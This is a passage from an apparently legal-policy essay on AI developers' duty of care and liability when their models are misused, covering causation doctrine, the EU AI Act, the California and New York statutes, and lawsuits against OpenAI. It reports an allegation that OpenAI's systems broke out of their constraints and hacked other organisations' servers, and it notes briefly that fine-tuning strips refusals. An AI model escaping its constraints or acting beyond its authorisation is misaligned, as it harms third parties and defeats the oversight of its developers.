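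Krook compares jailbreaking to altering a product after its sale, which can defeat a product liability claim in the United States. The comparison is weak for open-weight models, because developers publish the weights partly so that people can alter them.

According to Yao, a California law called AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The law deals with what the system did by itself, so a developer could still argue that a human criminal broke the chain of causation.

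The case is harder when a developer had poor filters but the attacker was skilled enough to beat excellent ones. The developer was careless, but better filters would not have stopped the attacker.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which carelessness causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea went to a London hospital. The doctor on duty did not examine him and told him to go home. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning that day. The judge found the hospital negligent, but the man's widow lost because he would have died even with proper treatment.

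In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. This rule can produce odd results in AI misuse cases. Suppose a careless developer leaves out a filter that would have stopped 40% of voice-cloning frauds, and 100 people lose money. The filter would have protected about 40 of them, but nobody knows which 40. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that the filter would have helped, so all 100 lose their cases. If the filter would have stopped 60% of the frauds, all 100 could win.

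The European Court of Human Rights requires less. Its judgment in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014) concerned a teacher who sexually abused a girl at an Irish primary school in 1973. Somebody had complained about him in 1971 to the school's manager, a local priest, who told no state authority. A government inspector visited six times between 1969 and 1973, but inspectors checked the quality of teaching, not how teachers treated children. Official guidance directed complaints to the manager, not the state. The judges held that Ireland should have had an effective way to detect and report abuse, and that proper action on the 1971 complaint "could reasonably have been expected" to spare the girl. They did not require proof that it would have. A developer's system is similar to Ireland's if it tells victims of misuse to complain only to the deployer and the developer never hears what they said.

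In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a group of older Swiss women told the European Court of Human Rights that their country was doing too little about climate change. The Swiss government's arguments implied that one small country's emissions made a negligible difference. The court found Switzerland in breach. Its test was whether reasonable measures the state had neglected could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, so nobody had to show that the harm would not have occurred but for the state's failure.

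The missing fraud filter would easily pass this test, because a 40% chance of stopping a fraud is a real prospect. A 1% chance is more doubtful, and the case law gives little help. Stoyanova (2024), in *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Question(s) of Causation*, calls the court's reasoning on causation confusing and says it is unclear how the judges applied the test to find a breach.

### Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice (2007) went further in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with these forces. Wesley Clark, an American general, testified about a later conversation with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. According to Clark, Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not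 to do this, but he didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this.

Serbia claimed that it was powerless. The judges found no evidence that it had taken any initiative to prevent the massacre, and held that it had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention. They said in paragraph 430 that it is irrelevant whether a state claims, "or even proves", that all the means reasonably at its disposal would have failed. They added that such a claim is generally difficult to prove and, more importantly, that several states that each did their duty might together have achieved what one alone could not.

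The judges confined the ruling to the Genocide Convention and said that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that under the judgment only manifest breaches make a state responsible. By analogy, the ruling is better authority against a developer that did nothing than against one whose filter was slightly worse than it should have been.

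When the judges considered compensation, they did ask whether the genocide would have happened anyway. Nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough to stop it, so Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had broken the law, but no money.

The same division would work for AI developers. A regulator that fines a company for having no fraud filter is punishing poor conduct and should not have to prove that the filter would have saved a particular couple's £4,000. If the couple sue for the £4,000, a court can fairly ask whether they would have lost it anyway.

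### Marginal risk

In AI policy, the argument that harm would have happened anyway usually appears as a claim about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this idea. Kapoor and colleagues wanted anyone who warns about open models to specify the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models increase the risk, and how easily society could defend itself against the increase. They applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to measure the marginal risk.

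If a library book explains how a poison works as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's explanation alone is little evidence that the chatbot added to the risk. The virology trial applied the same logic by comparing chatbots with the ordinary internet.

Developers have since used marginal risk to justify their decisions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines with Inkling. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check beforehand that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to admit publicly that it was making the change.

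The trouble is that the comparison changes with every release. Suppose an attack succeeds with a probability of 1.0% if the attacker has no AI model, 1.4% if he can use the models of a developer's rivals, and 1.5% once the developer adds its own. For 1,000 attempts, that means:

| Models available | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Rivals' models | 14 |
| Rivals' models and the new one | 15 |

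The developer can correctly say that it added only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. But AI models together added 0.5 points, raising the original risk by half. Both figures assume that the number of attempts stays the same, although a helpful model may encourage more people to try.

Every victim in this example would fail the but-for test. Only one of the 15 successful attacks depended on the new model, so a victim could show about a 7% chance that the model made the difference. Suing all the developers together would not help much, because only five of the 15 attacks depended on AI.

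Now suppose there is just one rival and the two models are equally good, so either alone would raise the probability to 1.4%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.1 points. If each accepts responsibility for only that amount, together they account for 0.2 points of the total increase of 0.5, and neither takes responsibility for the other 0.3. If ten companies offered interchangeable models, each could say that withdrawing its own would not lower the risk.

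One way to divide the whole 0.5 points is to average each developer's contribution over the possible orders of release. A developer adds 0.4 points if it releases first and 0.1 if it releases second, so each averages 0.25. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It is fairer than treating every developer as the last to release, but with many different models nobody could measure the contributions needed to calculate it.

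The gap also affects how much safety is worth buying. Suppose one attack is attempted each year, a successful attack does $2 billion of damage, and a filter that removes one model's contribution costs $4 million a year. If only one developer installs the filter, it prevents 0.1% of the $2 billion, or $2 million. That is less than the filter costs, so the Hand formula doesn't require either developer to install it. If both install it, they spend $8 million and prevent $10 million of damage, so the public is worse off when neither does.

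### "Someone else would release it"

Courts have faced a similar problem with fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, a strict but-for test would excuse those responsible for both. The Minnesota court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

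The comparison is imperfect because both fires reached the property, whereas a fraudster may use only one of the models. But the reason for the rule still applies, since two careless parties should not both escape liability by blaming each other. The International Court of Justice gave much the same reason in paragraph 430. Under a duty of conduct, each developer answers for its own carelessness, even if a rival was careless too.

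Marginal risk should still count when a court decides how much care was reasonable. A student who publishes a small model that is worse in every way than hundreds already online adds practically no danger, and should not have to pay for elaborate tests. But the comparison should change to include things nobody can now withdraw, such as textbooks and weights people have already downloaded, and leave out dangers that rivals could still correct by taking reasonable care, such as a competing chatbot with no filter. Otherwise the most careless company in the industry would set the standard for everyone else.

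Predictions about future releases deserve even less weight. A developer that says a rival will publish something equally dangerous next month is guessing, and the rival may be using the same guess about the developer to justify rushing its own release.

The availability of another tool also doesn't mean people would have used it. A determined intruder will try several models, but a teenager who could make a fake nude by pressing a button on a social network might never have installed an image model on his computer. A safeguard on the most convenient service therefore has a real chance of preventing opportunistic misuse like this, even when people could download a tool without one.

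### When a service becomes assistance

So far the developer's fault has been carelessness. A victim may also accuse the developer of helping the criminal, which is a more serious charge and harder to prove. The International Court of Justice distinguished the two kinds of fault in the Srebrenica case. Complicity required Serbia to have given aid knowing that genocide was about to happen or was under way, and the judges did not find this proved. For the failure to prevent genocide, it was enough that Serbia knew or should have known of a serious danger.

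In American law, secondary liability is responsibility for helping another person commit a wrong. The US Supreme Court considered how it applies to online services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms.

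The court unanimously rejected the claim. A company aids and abets a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it to help it succeed. These companies had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else and then failed to remove the group. The court added that even if they had a duty to remove such users, breaching it would not have turned their distant inaction into assistance with the attack. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a defendant that gave a great deal of help may be liable with less proof of what it knew. The court also left room for liability where a company provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would itself be assistance.

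In March 2026 the Supreme Court took a narrower view in a copyright case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing pirated music. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 customers for repeated piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

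All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that a company is responsible for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for that purpose. The record companies could show this only by proving that Cox had encouraged the infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement, meaning it had no other substantial use. It was not enough that Cox knew about the piracy and kept serving the customers.

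Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept the broader rules on aiding and abetting. They accepted that a court can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew. According to the law firm Procopio, they looked for a close connection between what the company knew, whom it was helping and how the help made the infringement succeed. They agreed that Cox was not liable because the notices identified only an internet connection, so Cox could not tell who in a household, or which neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had shared the music.

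Under the majority's rule, a website that advertises a tool for undressing classmates would risk liability, because the site encourages the wrong and the tool has little other use. A general chatbot would be safe even if its developer knew that some customers were fraudsters. But *Cox* is about copyright, and the majority relied partly on the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. In trademark law, the Supreme Court's 1982 test covers a supplier that continues to serve someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing, which is close to the language of due diligence. Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* has undermined that test.

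Ochoa also criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between products and services. The court had protected Sony in 1984 when people used its video recorders to copy television programmes, but Sony had no further contact with a recorder once it was sold. An internet provider such as Cox has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. By this reasoning, the developer of an open-weight model is more like Sony, and the developer of a closed model is more like Cox.

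A closed model's developer may be easier to blame than Cox was. The developer can often read what the user asked for, while Cox had only a notice about a connection. Its model may also write a fraudster's emails, which is more help than transmitting them. Closing a chatbot account is also milder than cutting off a family's internet, which Ochoa considers a disproportionate penalty for alleged piracy.

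Even so, aiding and abetting will usually be the wrong claim to bring against a developer. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of it, but OpenAI banned the account it had flagged and says it did not know about the attacker's second account. That is hard to describe as consciously helping her. The families' claim that OpenAI should have called the police does not depend on whether OpenAI wanted to help her, and neither *Taamneh* nor *Cox* decides it.

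The same facts can support both kinds of claim when a developer knows exactly what a customer is doing. Suppose a bank reports that someone is using an API account to write emails that trick the bank's customers into revealing their passwords. An employee of the developer reads the logs, confirms the report, and leaves the account open because it brings in $50,000 a month. Under the concurring justices' approach, a court could infer that the developer meant to help. If the court followed the stricter approach in *Cox* and declined to infer intent, the bank's customers could still argue that the developer was careless to keep the account open.

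## What existing law requires of developers

American negligence law comes closest to imposing a due diligence standard on AI developers. It applies to almost anyone whose carelessness injures another person. Newer laws on AI are more precise, but most cover only the largest developers and the most serious harms, and some require developers to describe their precautions without specifying how good they must be.

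### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, roughly the developers, of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the small biology models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

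6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²,

which is more than 400 times below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a misuser would. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Systemic risks include "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights that could spread widely. These duties apply even without a warning about a particular user or victim, because the developer has to look for the risks itself. Article 55 therefore resembles a state's general duty to protect the public more than the *Osman* duty to protect a known person.

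The duty to mitigate requires real prevention, but the Act does not specify how much. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 adds some detail. A company that signs it must write a safety framework, define in advance which risks it will accept, and release a model only if its risks meet those criteria. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Deadlines for a first report of a serious incident range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms.

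The Code's weakness is that each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge them. The Code's four specified risks also don't include ordinary fraud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

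The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share them. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid Article 55 by publishing the weights. The Code also requires safeguards that are robust enough, given how the developer releases the model, to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer that released a model's weights but tested only whether the unaltered model refuses harmful requests would probably not meet this requirement.

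Companies and individuals who modify someone else's model mostly don't take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change used more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but left Article 55 in place.

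The same amendments added the ban on AI tools for making fake nudes. The ban covers tools built for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. For this one kind of misuse, EU law therefore requires something close to due diligence even from developers whose models are far too small to fall under Article 55.

A victim of misuse cannot claim compensation under Article 55. Any claim depends on national law and on the revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

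### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive does little about misuse of AI models. The EU adopted it in 2024 to make large companies deal with human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains, and cut it back sharply in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Google and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, but most AI start-ups are not. Companies have to comply from July 2029.

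The standard is close to the one in human rights law. A company has an obligation of conduct to take "appropriate measures" against harms that it has identified or should have identified. Measures are appropriate if they suit the severity and likelihood of the harm and are reasonably available to the company.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes businesses that help to design, make or supply the product. Downstream, it includes only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. It does not include what customers do with the product, and the downstream definition does not mention services.

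For example, a developer would have to consider whether the contractors who label its training data work in abusive conditions, but not whether a customer uses its voice model to defraud pensioners. A website that distributes open weights on the developer's behalf might count as a partner, but the person who downloads them does not. The directive is much narrower here than the UN and OECD standards, which cover harm caused by a company's customers.

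The EU left customers' use out of the chain of activities. A lawyer might still argue that a fake nude made with a closed model comes from the developer's "own operations", because the model runs on the developer's computers. The text leaves room for that argument. But if it succeeded, the law would cover every customer's use of an online service and no customer's use of a physical product, and it is hard to believe that the EU intended this.

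National authorities will enforce the directive with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The 2026 revision removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue, so their right to sue will depend on each country's law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

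These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

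SB 53 does not require a developer's precautions to be reasonable. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly. But it must keep the promises it publishes, and publication lets customers, journalists and later a jury compare its framework with what other developers do.

The law also covers only a narrow set of foreseeable harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed type of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a hospital may fall outside the definition if an intruder directs the model through each step. Voice-cloning fraud, fake nudes and most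 shootings, including the one in Tumbler Ridge, also fall outside it.

SB 53 handles marginal risk better because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that already contains what its chatbot explained, but not to a rival's chatbot that gives the same explanation.

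The law applies to open-weight models because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. But it does not require the developer to test what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, so whether the developer does so depends on its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires disclosure, as SB 53 does. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state will set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million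 for later ones.

### The bill that required reasonable care

California had nearly enacted a much stronger law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of causing or materially enabling critical harms. These harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train.

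The words "materially enabling" extended the duty to cover misuse. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of this kind, even if it described the risk honestly. It would also have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut down every copy of the model under its control.

The duty of care also covered modified versions of a model, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computing power fine-tuning it. A developer that published a model's weights would therefore have had to consider beforehand how others could modify it. Supporters of open models understandably feared that this would make releases too risky, although the bill required only reasonable care.

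Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He was right that size is a crude guide to danger, since the image models behind most fake nudes are small. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power, and it requires less of their developers than the earlier bill did.

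Developers in California already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and the veto of SB 1047 did not change that. The bill would have made the duty clearer and let the attorney general act when a catastrophe was imminent, whereas a negligence claim can usually be brought only after someone is hurt.

### Negligence in American courts

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm by doing so. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty by default to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the victim need not be a customer. The duty mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. It is more limited for emotional harm and damage to reputation, and many courts restrict claims for purely financial losses. A person wounded in a shooting therefore has a simpler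 claim than a girl whose classmate faked a nude of her or a couple who lost their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice.

The best-known ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal court in Florida. A mother sued after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with characters on the company's app. The judge's reasoning about duty could extend to misuse that harms others, although in this case the user harmed himself.

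The company argued that it had no special relationship with the boy, like that between a hospital and a patient in its custody, and so owed him no duty of care. The judge relied on a different rule of Florida law, under which someone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care if they can control that risk. She held that the mother's allegations met this test, because the company allegedly knew of the dangers and had released the app to the public. Foreseeability and control are also two of the factors that human rights courts use.

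The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the allegations were true. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether it had been careless.

Lawsuits over violence against other people have not got much further. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims, and told him that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

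OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI may well have lacked actual knowledge, but its argument is less convincing for constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known. A question about when a university building is busy is innocent by itself, like the chemistry student's questions about poisons, but a conversation about the publicity value of shooting children is not. If the authorities' account is accurate, a court should ask whether a reasonable monitoring system would have detected that conversation.

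In another case, which had not involved a death, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, a doctrine that applies, for example, to a person who lends a car to someone they know, or should know, is likely to drive it dangerously.

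Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI suspended the man's account on 8 April, the day it says it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. He did not rule that OpenAI had been negligent, but his order shows that a court can require an easy, temporary precaution on evidence that would not yet prove a claim for damages. Similarly, the European judges in *Kotilainen* thought the Finnish police should have taken the student's gun.

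Negligent entrustment suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer can withdraw access to a closed model but cannot recall published weights. A victim of an open model's misuse would have to argue that the developer was careless to publish the weights, and American courts have given little guidance on that. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they do over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. They also point out that many victims will never learn that a criminal used AI, so some careless developers will never face a claim.

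### Is a chatbot a product?

Victims can also sue under product liability law. A product can be defective because its design is unreasonably dangerous or because it lacks an adequate warning. Depending on the state, the victim may not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Product liability law was written for things like cars and water heaters, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas in its characters' conversations. The same distinction could help a victim of misuse whose complaint is about design, such as the lack of a system for recognising violent plans, rather than about words, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about ammunition.

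National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that a California court coordinated in February, in which users or their families say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. It reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If the court decides that ChatGPT is purely a service, the product liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims can continue.

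In many states, a victim who claims a design defect must also show that a safer design was feasible. The National Law Review says this could be difficult because nobody programs a model's individual answers. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. But a victim does not need to explain the model's choice of words to propose a filter. A court could compare the service with and without the filter, just as it could compare a saw with and without a guard.

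Warnings are less useful against misuse. A fraud warning on a voice-cloning model will not deter a fraudster, and the people he phones will never see it. A duty to warn helps here only if it requires developers to alert a likely victim or the police, which is closer to the duty in *Tarasoff* than to the one in product liability.

Most of these cases are still at an early stage. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar one in a California court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that OpenAI objected to the duplicate proceedings, and that its objection did not address whether it had done anything wrong.

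### Free speech and Section 230

Developers have two defences that few other manufacturers can use. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including the right to receive information. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided.

In *Garcia* the company argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let it rely on its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She found that the company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman draws attention to the words "at this stage", which leave the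 question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory".

The critics are right that a chatbot's answer can matter to a reader even if no person wrote it. A law forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion, for example, would restrict what people can learn. But persuading a court of this would not protect a developer against every misuse claim. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers whose instructions the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit.

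The publisher in *Rice* had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended to help criminals. An ordinary AI developer would not concede that, so *Rice* does not settle cases in which a company was merely careless. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the Florida State University case is now contesting the same free speech defence.

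Section 230 is probably the weaker defence. It protects a social network when a user posts a libel, because the user wrote it, but when a chatbot drafts a fraudster's email, the developer's own system produces the text. For this reason, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says that AI companies probably cannot rely on the law. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots, but the court in *Garcia* did not decide the point. A developer could still argue that the user supplied the harmful content, for example if a chatbot only translated a threat the user had written.

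### Florida against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) also names Sam Altman personally. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer protection law. Much of the complaint is about harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users, particularly children, but it also alleges that the company helped mass shooters.

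The state quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 to show that the danger was foreseeable. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. Altman had also publicly named biological weapons and hacking as reasons to worry about AI. To show carelessness, the state alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, allowed one week for safety tests that needed months, and overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

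The allegation about testing is much more damaging than the one about the warning. Nearly every developer knows that its model could help criminals, and saying so is part of being careful. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour because warnings are evidence that a risk was foreseeable. A court can reduce that pressure by accepting that the risk was foreseeable and focusing on what the company did about it. Proof that OpenAI rushed its testing would count heavily against the company, but the state would still have to connect the rushed testing to particular harms.

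Florida's argument about design is less convincing. The safer designs it proposes include listening to OpenAI's scientists and keeping its safety teams, which are management practices rather than features of a chatbot. The state's argument would be stronger if it identified a filter or monitoring system that the company could have used and showed what that system would have stopped.

The consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The wording is close to that of *Osman*, but it concerns the company's knowledge of its own conduct rather than of a dangerous user.

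In September, a federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Such an order would turn a lawsuit about past conduct into something like a licensing system, run by one judge for one company. Part of the state's evidence concerned a problem other than misuse, namely incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke out of their constraints and hacked other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

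Florida is also pursuing a criminal investigation, opened in April, over the Florida State University shooting, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean either company broke the law.

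The agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A developer deceives customers if, for example, it claims to monitor for fraud but doesn't. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This unfairness test resembles the Hand formula, and a company can fail it without breaking a promise.

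*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) shows how the unfairness rule can apply to misuse. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where people could create cheques and have them sent to others. It did too little to check that users were entitled to draw on the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. Neovi froze more than 13,000 Qchex accounts for fraud but kept the service running. It argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the appeals court held it responsible for its own conduct because it had created and delivered the cheques while knowing how much fraud its system attracted.

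A closed voice-cloning service that keeps attracting fraudsters and never checks for consent would be in a similar position. The FTC would not have to prove that the victims were its customers or that the company wanted to help anyone commit fraud. The precedent is weaker for developers who release open weights, because Neovi produced and delivered each cheque itself.

### Federal policy in 2026

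The United States has no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models, but the government has influenced releases in other ways. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and calls the result licensing in practice.

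This can prevent misuse more directly than SB 53, since the government can stop a release before anyone is harmed. But it is hard to call it a due diligence standard, because a developer can't know how much care is enough without knowing what the government is testing for. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Export controls are also a poor tool for open weights, because American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely download, and they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

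Members of Congress have made three major proposals to replace this arrangement with a statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not define how much prevention a developer owes, except through the power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before an advanced model's release, so the developer would have to satisfy the regulator beforehand instead of defending its choices in court afterwards. The tests for approval would determine how demanding that requirement is.

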